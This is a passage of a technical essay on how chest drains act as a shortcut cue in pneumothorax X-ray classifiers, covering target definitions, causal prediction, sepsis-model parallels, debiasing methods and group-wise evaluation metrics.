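An X-ray archive is likely to violate exchangeability, because breathlessness and oxygen levels influence whether doctors insert a drain but do not appear on the image. If the hospital has recorded these, developers can weight the untreated patients. If one in four patients of a certain type goes without a drain, for example, each untreated patient of that type counts as four. Weighting fails for tension pneumothorax because doctors treat it immediately, which leaves almost no untreated patients.

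Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, use the term "treatment drop-in" for treatment that begins between the prediction and the outcome. They recommend taking the effect of treatment from outside sources such as clinical trials, which would avoid estimating it from biased hospital data. A drain already on the X-ray is simpler to handle, because developers can give it to the model as an input. But *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* notes that this input does not account for treatment that starts later.

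The four predictimands correspond roughly to the four pneumothorax targets, although van Geloven and colleagues deal with future events and the pneumothorax targets describe the present. Visible pneumothorax ignores treatment, since air counts with or without a drain. Reported pneumothorax resembles the composite of disease and treatment, because the diagnosis can stay in the report after the air has gone if a tube is present. Untreated pneumothorax counts the disease only until a drain goes in. In the 1,000 images, these three targets have 80, 110 and 30 positives, the same ranking as the dialysis risks of 43%, 95% and 34%. Actionable pneumothorax requires more than the as-if-untreated risk, because the doctor also needs to know how much the new step would help.

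Some uses of prediction models do not require causal reasoning. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reject a claim by other psychiatrists that non-causal prediction models may be futile at best and harmful at worst. They reply that these models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, which does not require knowing its causes. For instance, a hospital manager who wants to know how many beds patients with chest drains will occupy next week should use a model that assumes current practice.

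### Asthma and pneumonia deaths

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits the best-known case of treatment distorting a medical prediction. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of their programs learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

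The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that produced the low death rate. The hospital needed to know each patient's risk without admission, but the model had learned the risk under existing treatment.

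On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. With the neural network, they could have fixed the asthma problem but would not have known what similar patterns remained.

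Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and they suspect that early or aggressive care explains those patterns too.

The possible repairs show why the target matters. Deleting asthma from the inputs treats patients with asthma as average, when their risk without hospital care is much higher. An expert can instead make the weight for asthma positive, using medical knowledge that isn't in the data. A third option is to record every asthma patient as having died, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this confuses care with death. It is also an extreme version of counting treatment as an outcome, much as a report-derived label can count a drained, healthy-looking lung as a pneumothorax.

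Asthma lowers the recorded risk because it prompts treatment that prevents the outcome. A drain shows that the patient has already been treated, which is evidence of the diagnosis, so it raises the chance of a positive label. In both cases, the model fits its labels well but misleads anyone who uses the score to decide who needs treatment.

### Sepsis alerts before and after clinicians act

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a closer parallel, because patients' records contain traces of treatment that a model can use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic sells and many US hospitals use. The model calculates a risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics.

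The test covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, and 4.9% of the patients developed sepsis. For each stay, the team took the highest score before a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier and measured performance again.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
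| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance, and its PPV was 5%, about the same as picking patients at random.

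Reliance on treatment explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is fair, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would have happened without treatment data.

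A revised version of the Epic model does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on scores produced before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the team also excluded scores produced after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate. So sepsis models can be accurate before treatment begins, but developers need to test theirs with the earlier cut-off to find out whether it is.

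The choice of sepsis definition also matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one locally trained copy of the revised model against three definitions, using the same 198,494 visits. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. For the definition used in training, excluding scores after the first order for cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but excluding those after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75.

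The equivalent test for pneumothorax would use only X-rays taken before anyone had inserted a drain or recorded the diagnosis. Removing drained patients from the test set only partly achieves this, because it leaves in patients whose pneumothorax doctors already know about and are observing.

### Separate outputs for air and tube

Graf and colleagues trained separate networks to detect the air and the tube so that their system could distinguish treated from untreated patients. To find missed cases, they search for *A* without *D* or *R*, in the notation above. The networks check the image, and a text program checks the report.

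The pneumothorax score combines three networks. One classifies an image cropped to the lungs, one outlines the air, and one examines patches at the top and bottom of each lung, where a small pneumothorax is most likely to be. A fourth network detects tubes on the uncropped image. Its AUROC was 0.977 for standard chest tubes and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, a thinner type with a curled end.

On a public test set labeled by radiologists, the combined pneumothorax score had an AUROC of 0.960 with tubes and 0.948 without. CheXNet had 0.914 and 0.816 on the same images. The overall AUROCs match the weighted averages of the two groups, so the team apparently used the same negatives for both. Only 39 of the 195 pneumothoraces had no tube, so the results without tubes are fairly uncertain. The patch network on its own also scored clearly higher with tubes (0.946 against 0.878), so having a separate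 output for tubes does not by itself stop a pneumothorax network from relying on them.

Excluding every study with a tube suits a search for missed findings, but it excludes too much when the tube was placed for something other than a pneumothorax. Graf and colleagues illustrate a missed case in which the report described fluid around both lungs but did not mention air. If a doctor had inserted a tube to drain the fluid before that X-ray, the system would have skipped the study. It would also skip all ten invented patients with a worsening pneumothorax, who have both a tube and a report of pneumothorax.

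Keeping the outputs separate at least lets a hospital change the rule without retraining the networks. It could, for example, stop excluding drained patients whose pneumothorax has grown since the last X-ray. A single score for "untreated pneumothorax" would not allow this, because it would be low for every patient with a drain.

### A target restricted by size

*Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) used the amount of air to judge which pneumothoraces were actionable. The team wanted to move urgent cases up the reading list when a radiologist might not see them for hours, such as overnight. Six radiologists sorted 13,292 X-rays by eye into five groups: none, trace, small, moderate and large. Only moderate and large pneumothoraces counted as positive. Traces, which the team defined as too small to see clearly, counted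 as negative, and the team left small pneumothoraces out of the training set.

They included the traces mainly because many patients with only a trace of air left have a drain, so labeling their images negative gave the network more examples of a drain without the target. Suppose that 30 of the 40 drained patients with stable air in the 1,000 images have only a trace. Counting them as negative reduces the risk with a drain from 0.50 to 0.20. This makes the drain a weaker cue without editing images or adding drain labels.

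The team selected two networks, one for high sensitivity and the other for high specificity. They flagged these shares of the test images:

| Radiologists' category | Images | High-sensitivity network | High-specificity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,352 | 8% | 3% |
| Trace | 201 | 19% | 4% |
| Small | 289 | 39% | 28% |
| Moderate | 124 | 81% | 78% |
| Large | 24 | 100% | 88% |

Both networks largely worked as the team intended, finding most of the larger pneumothoraces and flagging far fewer of the small ones. The high-sensitivity network flagged traces more than twice as often as images without air. It may have detected the faint air or responded to the drains. Taylor and colleagues broke down their results by size but not by drain status, so we don't know how the traces affected the network's use of drains.

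Size is also an imperfect guide to who needs action. A target based on size includes a large pneumothorax that a drain is emptying but misses a small one in a patient who is struggling to breathe. According to BMJ Best Practice, US doctors still use size to decide on treatment but give more weight to how unwell the patient is. Taylor and colleagues worked in the US, so their target fits local practice better than it fits the British guideline by Roberts and colleagues, which has dropped size as a reason for invasive treatment.

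### Objections to using the need for action as a target

Often, nobody can tell from a single X-ray whether a patient needs a new step. Two patients can have identical images when one is comfortable and the other is short of oxygen, or when one lung is re-expanding and the other is collapsing again. This is a problem with using the image alone, and developers can add the previous X-ray, the patient's oxygen level and the amount of air coming through the drain. If they have only the image, the score can still reflect the uncertainty. When three in ten patients with a certain type of image need action, 0.3 is the correct score for all ten. A classifier of visible pneumothorax could give all ten a score near 1, but only because it predicts whether a pneumothorax is visible, rather than whether the patient needs action.

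Another objection is that the need for action depends on symptoms and guidelines, so the labels will go out of date. Guidelines do conflict. ACI's *Evidence review diagnosis treatment traumatic pneumothorax*, written for hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, concludes that most stable patients with a traumatic pneumothorax can safely go without a drain. RCEMLearning's *Simple Pneumothorax*, a British teaching page for emergency doctors, recommends a drain for most traumatic pneumothoraces visible on an X-ray. If a hospital drained every visible pneumothorax, all 30 undrained patients with air in the 1,000 images would need action. If 85% of them could wait, as in the trial of conservative care, only four or five would. An undrained patient's chance of needing action would fall from 0.033 to about 0.005 with no change in the images.

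Developers who choose this target therefore have to state which guideline they used and relabel the data when it changes. Targeting visible pneumothorax avoids this problem, because new treatment advice does not alter whether an image shows air. A practical compromise is to train networks to report the air, its size and the drain, and let each hospital combine these with the patient's symptoms under its current guideline. A mistake in one output can affect the final decision, so the hospital would have to test the combination as well as each output.

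The most serious objection is that the labels may come from the decisions that the classifier should improve. If a developer labels an X-ray "actionable" when a doctor inserted a drain within 24 hours, a dangerous pneumothorax that everyone overlooked gets a negative label, and one that a doctor drained unnecessarily gets a positive label. The classifier would learn the doctors' habits, including their mistakes. HETI's *Clinical Update 552 February 2020* (2020) identifies a related problem in the trial of conservative care. The trial counted needing an intervention as a bad outcome for patients under observation, but the comparison group received an intervention as standard treatment. Needing a drain later is therefore a poor measure of harm.

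Sepsis research has this problem too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as possibly infected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would count as not having sepsis, so the labels depend on clinicians' later decisions even when a test uses only scores from before treatment.

One solution is to ask clinicians what they would do without telling them what happened. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition. Eight cases are too few to train a model, but they show that a label can be late for the decision it is supposed to support.

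A pneumothorax panel could work in the same way. Its members would see the current and previous X-rays, the symptoms and the state of any drain, and say whether they would change the treatment. They would disagree, as British clinicians did over observation and aspiration in the survey by Hallifax and colleagues, and the label could record the share who would act. The label would still measure what doctors recommend, which may differ from what helps patients. Randomized trials can check the recommendations, at least for the kinds of patients doctors are willing to enroll. The panel would also need to see plenty of patients whose drains are failing, so the dataset could not exclude drained patients.

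## What is gained and lost by removing the drain

Developers who want a classifier to ignore chest drains can erase the tube from the X-rays, penalize the network for using features that reveal the tube, or train the network to locate the air. All of these methods discard information. Whether the loss matters depends on the target and on what readers of the score already know.

### Erasing the tube

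Covering the drain with a uniform patch requires only a program that can find the drain. The developer has to cover the drain in the training images and in every image that a hospital submits. Some images without drains also need patches of the same shape, or the model can learn to treat a patch as a sign of a drain. A patch also hides whatever lies behind it, which may include part of the pleural line, since a drain for pneumothorax should end in the pleural space.

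An image generator can paint in plausible lung instead, but if it has learned to associate drains with air, it may remove the air as well. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) mention another option, masking the background, in their survey of earlier methods in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. Masking everything outside the lungs would hide text at the edge of the film, but not a drain that crosses the lung.

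Even a perfect edit leaves other signs of treatment in the image, which a network can use instead.

The labels stay the same too. On day 4, the invented patient had a tube, an expanded lung and a positive label. With the tube edited out, the image looks like a healthy chest but is still labelled as a pneumothorax. The tube had been a shortcut to that label, and without it the label is an error with no visible basis in the image.

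### Penalizing features that reveal the drain

In adversarial training, a small second network is trained to predict whether the image shows a drain, using the main network's internal numbers, or features. Training also adjusts the main network to make those predictions worse, a step called gradient reversal. If this works, the second network does no better than chance. The image stays whole, but the main network may lose features that usually accompany a drain along with those of the drain itself.

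In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician asked a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, for a pneumothorax classifier on ChestX-ray14 that depended less on drains. The agent trained a drain detector on a small public set of annotations and used it to label the other images. It then balanced the training images by pneumothorax and drain status, and added gradient reversal and two general methods for preventing overconfidence.

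| Measure | Without these steps | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between pneumothorax predictions and drains | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false positives that occurred on drained images | 40% | 19% |
| AUROC without drains, SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| AUROC without drains, VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC without drains, Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related when a third, here presumably the label, is held fixed. If drains had played no role, about 16% of the false positives would have been images with drains, so little reliance on drains seems to remain. The agent made several changes at once, so the results can't show how much gradient reversal contributed.

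At its default threshold, the new classifier found 68% of pneumothoraces without a drain and 55% of those with one. According to the agent's user guide, nobody has validated the classifier for patients who already have a drain. Zhao and colleagues don't give the earlier sensitivity for these patients, so the 55% may result from removing the cue, the smaller amount of air left after treatment, or both.

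### Independence overall and within each label

Scores can be independent of the drain either overall or within each label. Overall independence requires drained and undrained images to have the same distribution of scores. Independence within each label requires this only among images with the same label, so drained positives must have the same score distribution as undrained positives, and likewise for negatives.

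Overall independence, where a detector flags drained and undrained images at the same rate, is usually a bad goal. In the 1,000 invented images from the discussion of targets, 50 of the 100 drained images show air, as do 30 of the 900 undrained ones. A perfect detector of air would therefore flag 50% of drained images and 3.3% of undrained ones, even if it never used the drain as a cue. To flag both groups at the overall rate of 8%, it would have to flag eight drained images and 72 undrained ones, missing at least 42 drained pneumothoraces and raising at least 42 false alarms among undrained patients.

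A perfect detector does meet the requirement within each label, provided the label records visible air. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* lists two established training methods that aim to meet this form of the requirement. Balancing the training images, as Zhao and colleagues' agent did, removes much of the conflict, because a perfect detector satisfies both requirements when drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax.

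Report-derived labels cause a problem even if the score only has to be independent of the drain within each label. Of the 80 drained images whose report records a pneumothorax, only 50 show air, but all 30 undrained ones do. A perfect detector of air therefore gives an average score of 0.625 to drained positives and 1 to undrained positives. A penalty for this difference would push the network to give higher scores to drained images without air. The tube is the easiest way to recognize these images, so the penalty could teach the network to use the drain.

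### Training on the location of the air

With a single label per image, every part of a positive image counts as positive, including the tube. Saab and colleagues studied the effect of labels that give location more precisely. In their model, a pixel counts as positive if it lies within a set distance of the abnormality. As that distance shrinks, the positive region narrows from the whole image to the exact outline of the abnormality, and most of the tube's pixels become negative.

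They illustrated this with 150 artificial images, in which a small pale square stood for the disease and a larger dark square for the spurious cue. Every diseased training image also contained the cue. Tighter labels marked less background as positive, and the cue then carried less information about the label.

On real X-rays, Saab and colleagues measured a "robust AUROC", which tests performance when the usual link between tube and disease no longer helps.

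| Label | Robust AUROC | Annotator's work per positive image |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.46 | one click |
| Box around the air | 0.72 | a few clicks |
| Outline of the air | 0.82 | about 100 clicks |

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but Saab and colleagues gained about five points of robust AUROC with few labeled images by using training methods that learn partly from similarities between images or pixels. Rueckel and colleagues had two medical students draw outlines and experts verify them, which left less work for radiologists. Their algorithm trained fully on outlines still did somewhat better when a tube was present.

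Saab and colleagues' theory assumes that the cue and the disease occupy separate parts of the image, though they acknowledge that chest tubes and pneumothorax overlap a little. A well-placed tube ends in the pleural space, so some of its pixels may lie inside the pneumothorax outline and count as positive.

Restricting a network to the abnormal region can also discard useful evidence. Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, tested methods that force a network to focus only on the abnormality and found that they did no better than ordinary training. Some of the surrounding image was helpful. Masks that covered all the relevant regions improved these methods on images from new sources, but beating ordinary training also required more training data. In a tension pneumothorax, for example, the displaced heart and windpipe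 are useful signs that lie outside the air. A network penalized for using anything outside the outline of the air loses these signs, although they remain available to a network trained to draw that outline.

### The price of leaving the drain out

Log loss measures the quality of a forecast by the probability it gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, a forecast of 0.5 costs one bit and a forecast of 1 for the right answer costs nothing. Let *Y* be the target, *D* the presence of a drain and *X* the rest of the image. The best possible forecast from *X* alone has an average loss of H(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Adding *D* reduces it to H(*Y* | *X*, *D*). The penalty for leaving the drain out is the difference:

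H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = I(*Y*; *D* | *X*).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the drain adds about the target beyond what the rest of the image provides. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the presence of a drain does not change the probability of *Y* among images that are otherwise alike.

In the 1,000 invented images, let *X* be whether the image shows air. For reported pneumothorax, the uncertainty all comes from the 920 images without air, 30 of which have a positive report. A forecaster who ignores drains must give each a probability of 30/920, at an average cost of 0.207 bits. A forecaster who uses them gives 0 to the 870 undrained images, at no cost, and 0.6 to the 50 drained ones, at 0.971 bits each. The same calculation for the other targets gives:

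| Target | Average loss without *D* (bits) | Average loss with *D* (bits) | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported | 0.191 | 0.049 | 0.142 |
| Untreated | 0.076 | 0 | 0.076 |
| Actionable | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.013 |

The penalty is largest for reported pneumothorax. It is zero for visible pneumothorax only because *X* is enough here to determine whether there is air, which would not be true if the pleural line were faint.

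The formula assumes that the forecast is the best possible for the hospital that uses it. In the earlier two-hospital example, ignoring the drain worsens the forecasts at hospital A by 0.14 bits per patient. But if hospital B adopts hospital A's forecasts unchanged, ignoring the drain improves them by 0.06 bits per patient, because the two hospitals drain different shares of their patients.

### What the treating team already knows

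The information penalty measures how well a score predicts the target, but a doctor wants to learn something new from the score. A team that has just inserted a drain learns nothing from a score that only detects the drain, even if the score has a low log loss.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, describe such models as looking over clinicians' shoulders. They trained neural networks on hospital billing records, which list the tests and treatments a patient received but not the results. The data covered 42.9 million admissions at 973 hospitals, and the networks used only records from the day of admission. Their AUROCs were fairly close to those published for models that used full medical records.

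| Outcome | Billing records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

These figures suggest that much of such models' performance comes from clinicians' decisions. They do not prove this for the models with full records, which other researchers had tested on different patients at two hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also found that demographic and admission details alone accounted for most of the performance, so only part of it can come from the tests and treatments clinicians ordered.

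Their account of how this can mislead applies well to drains. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but a model that responds to the order still predicts a high risk. Similarly, a classifier that responds to the tube will keep predicting a pneumothorax after the lung has expanded, until someone takes the tube out.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first outperform one based only on what clinicians did. For pneumothorax, the equivalent baseline is a program that detects only drains. In the 1,000 images, that program had an AUROC of 0.85 for reported pneumothorax, so a classifier that scored 0.85 on such labels would have given no evidence that it could detect pneumothorax from the lung itself.

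They also suggest that a disagreement between a model based on clinicians' actions and one based on the image could reveal a mistake. An obvious case is a patient whose image shows air but who has no drain and no diagnosis. The comparison works only if the image model does not use the drain. Otherwise, the absence of a drain lowers both scores and hides the disagreement.

If the team knows about the drain, it can add that information itself. At hospital A, the odds of pneumothorax given a possible pleural line are 70 to 63, or 1.11, before anyone considers the drain. Drains are 16 times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in those without (80% against 5%). A doctor who multiplies the odds by 16 gets a probability of 0.95, the same as a classifier that uses both signs. If the classifier has already counted the drain and the doctor counts it again, the probability rises to 0.996. Leaving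 the drain out of the score prevents this double counting.

### Where the lost information matters

Leaving the drain out of a score for visible pneumothorax loses nothing important for the treating team, or for a radiologist who opens the image and sees the tube. The loss is more serious if a program acts on the score before anyone looks at the image, or if the user knows nothing about the patient, as in the archive search described earlier.

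Identifying an untreated pneumothorax requires knowing whether the patient has a chest drain. That information can come from a separate drain detector, like the one Graf and colleagues built, or from the hospital's records.

Judging whether a pneumothorax needs action takes more than knowing whether a drain is present. A clinician who suspects that a drain has failed wants to know where its tip and holes lie, whether the tube is kinked and whether the remaining air is near it. Suppose the tube is visibly out of place in six of the ten invented drained patients whose pneumothorax is worsening, and in two of the 40 whose pneumothorax is stable. The risk of needing action is then 6/8, or 0.75, if the tube is out of place and 4/42, or 0.10, if it is not. If we knew only that a drain was present, we would assign all 50 patients a risk of 0.20.

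When the tube's position is included, the penalty for ignoring the tube rises from 0.013 to 0.023 bits per image. The average over 1,000 images is still small because the whole penalty comes from the 80 patients with air. But for the six patients with a misplaced tube and worsening air, ignoring the tube could mean that nobody checks the drain in time.

Erasing the tube destroys this evidence. Successful gradient reversal should destroy it too, because any feature that shows where a tube lies also shows that there is one. Training on outlines of the air may preserve the evidence, but does not teach the network to report it. Developers who want to detect failing drains would need labels for the tube's position and perhaps a separate output for it.

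### Recalibrating each drain group

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, by Kina and Petersen, corrects the final score without changing the image or the network. Kina and Petersen start from the premise that ordinary training tends to calibrate each group to its own prevalence. If 75% of drained training images and 25% of undrained ones show a pneumothorax, the average score will be close to 0.75 for drained images and 0.25 for undrained ones. When they tested one such classifier on images with equal prevalence in both groups, it was overconfident about drained patients and underconfident about the rest.

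The correction converts a score *r* from the prevalence in its own group, π_g, to a common prevalence, π*:

f(*r*) = (π*/π_g) *r* / [(π*/π_g) *r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − *r*)].

Suppose a drained patient has a score of 0.9, an undrained patient has 0.5 and the common prevalence is 0.5.

- Drained, π_g = 0.75: 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the new score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.
- Undrained, π_g = 0.25: 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.333, so the new score is 1/1.333 = 0.75.

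Both images contained the same evidence of air, which tripled the odds from 3 to 9 for the drained patient and from 1/3 to 1 for the undrained one. The original scores differed only because the groups started with different odds. A different common prevalence would change both new scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

This also explains a well-known conflict in research on algorithmic fairness. Suppose positives have an average score of *a* and negatives an average of *b*, whether or not they have a drain. If each group is also calibrated to its own prevalence, then 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* = 0.75 and 0.25*a* + 0.75*b* = 0.25. The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is a perfect classifier. Calibrating both groups to the same prevalence removes the conflict.

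In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group's validation images, weighted to give positives and negatives equal influence. They then measured AUROC on aligned cases (drained positives and undrained negatives) and misaligned cases (undrained positives and drained negatives). These are the CheXpert results for networks after ordinary training:

| Network | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
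|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.899 | 0.731 | 0.640 | 0.895 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.878 | 0.692 | 0.577 | 0.848 |

Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet still held diagnostic information that its final step had obscured. The results support this, since a network that detected only drains would have ended near 0.5. But the remaining signal could include other traces of the illness or its treatment that differ between positives and negatives with the same drain status.

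The two foundation models did better on misaligned cases after the correction. The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain now lowers the predicted probability of pneumothorax. Or drained patients may have had less air left to detect, in which case a score unaffected by the drain would show the same pattern. The published AUROCs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Aligned performance fell sharply, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of patients. If each correction curve only rises, it preserves the order of patients within a drain group, so AUROC can change only for pairs with different drain status. In data like the training set, where three-quarters of positives and a quarter of negatives had drains, aligned pairs make up 9/16 of all positive-negative pairs and misaligned pairs 1/16, and the DenseNet's overall AUROC would fall by about 0.12.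 In a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, it would rise by about 0.06.

The method also needs each patient's correct drain status at the time of prediction. If a detector wrongly detects a drain in the undrained patient with a score of 0.5, the correction lowers the score to 0.25 instead of raising it to 0.75. Kina and Petersen's drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They could discard the doubtful images, but a hospital can't leave out patients whose drain status is uncertain, though its records may show who has a drain.

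An advantage over erasing the tube is that a hospital can reverse the correction with its own figures. Evidence that triples the odds would give these risks at the two invented hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Without a drain | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The drain information is still available, and the hospital can choose whether to include it. Either choice gives an estimate of the risk of pneumothorax, though. To estimate the risk of actionable pneumothorax, a hospital would need labels for that target and evidence about the tube's position, which a yes-or-no drain status does not contain.

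### Asking a language model which features to ignore

Every method described so far requires someone to suspect the drain in advance or to outline the air. An experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tested whether a language model could identify the suspect features instead. In the training set, 576 CheXpert images had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 had neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

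The researchers used a network already trained on chest X-rays and did not train it further. A second program, a sparse autoencoder, split the network's internal numbers into 12,288 features that often correspond to something recognizable. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated positive from negative images. They showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which each feature was strongest, with the relevant areas highlighted, and the model scored the feature from 0 to 10.

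They ran this with two sets of instructions. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain and asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the second, they did not mention drains and asked whether the feature marked something "not itself evidence of pneumothorax" that might still occur with the label.

| | "Tube" instruction | "Not itself evidence" instruction |
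|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 24 | 38 |
| Kept under both instructions | 18 | 18 |
| Kept under this instruction only | 6 | 20 |
| Examples | drains and catheters | drains, heart-monitor leads, text markers, image borders |

The researchers used the chosen features to sort a further set of X-rays into those that probably showed a chest drain and those that probably didn't. They used the differences between the two groups to calculate directions in the network's internal numbers, then trained a simple classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions.

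Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Under both instructions, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, and the two instructions performed about equally well. The broader instruction caught more suspect cues but did not clearly improve results on this test, which measured only the effect of drains. That instruction might matter more at a hospital where text markers or monitor leads also predicted the label.

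The comparison is coarse because each test group had only 25 images, so one image changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also still used drain labels to balance the X-rays they sorted and to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

Both instructions also defined the target in advance as the presence of a pneumothorax. The broader instruction works without naming the drain because a tube is not itself evidence of air. If the target were a pneumothorax that needs action, a tube that had slipped out of the pleural space would be evidence, and a classifier trained under either instruction could ignore it.

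## What the groups should be

Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups the developers choose. For chest drains, they nearly always use the four combinations of label and drain status. These groups work well for testing whether a network relies on the drain, but less well for testing whether it finds the patients a hospital is looking for, because patients in the same group can need very different care and changing the target moves patients between groups.

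### Who is in each group

If the target is visible pneumothorax, the 1,000 invented images from the discussion of targets divide like this:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Air visible | 40 stable, 10 worsening | 20 that need action, 10 that can wait |
| No air visible | 30 re-expanded lungs, 20 drains for other reasons | 870 |

The drained negatives are a mixed group. Thirty are patients whose treatment has worked and who may be about to have the tube removed. The other 20 may never have had a pneumothorax, since doctors placed their drains for fluid or after surgery. A false alarm could keep the tube in too long in a patient whose lung has healed. In a patient with fluid, it could send the team looking for a complication that isn't there. The drained positives are mixed too, since some only need time and others have a blocked tube.

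When labels come from reports, the 30 patients with re-expanded lungs count as drained positives, bringing that group to 80, and only the 20 patients with fluid or recent surgery remain as drained negatives. "Accuracy on drained negatives" is therefore measured on different kinds of patients in ChestX-ray14, where the labels come from reports, and in SIIM-ACR, where they come from masks.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 2,379 SIIM-ACR images with a pneumothorax and the same number without. It split the positive images into quarters by mask size.

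| | Tube | No tube | Share with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 457 | 138 | 77% |
| Second quarter | 441 | 154 | 74% |
| Third quarter | 433 | 161 | 73% |
| Largest quarter | 422 | 173 | 71% |
| No pneumothorax | 266 | 2,113 | 11% |

Drains are slightly more common with small pneumothoraces, as expected if drains remove air. Testing a classifier on "small pneumothorax" in this dataset therefore means testing it mostly on treated patients. To check for this, Li and colleagues split the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces by whether the patient had a drain. They concluded that the foundation models they tested used drains as a shortcut for classifying images, and that the shortcut failed when the task was to outline the air.

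Some studies omit one or more of these groups. The tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had no drained negatives. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded every image with a drain, which left only the two undrained groups. Both systems had AUROCs above 0.94, and drains can't have inflated those figures. But the systems were meant for intensive and emergency care, where many patients have drains, and the test didn't measure how well the systems work for those patients.

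### A group with nobody in it

The same 1,000 images fill the four groups differently for each target.

| Target | Drained positives | Undrained positives | Drained negatives | Undrained negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 50 | 30 | 50 | 870 |
| Reported | 80 | 30 | 20 | 870 |
| Untreated | 0 | 30 | 100 | 870 |
| Actionable | 10 | 20 | 90 | 880 |

If the target is untreated pneumothorax, the group of positive patients with drains is empty by definition, because a drain is a treatment. Accuracy on that group is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined. Worst-group accuracy, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines as the minimum over all combinations of label and cue, is therefore undefined too.

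Several training methods fail for the same reason. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the model to reduce the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

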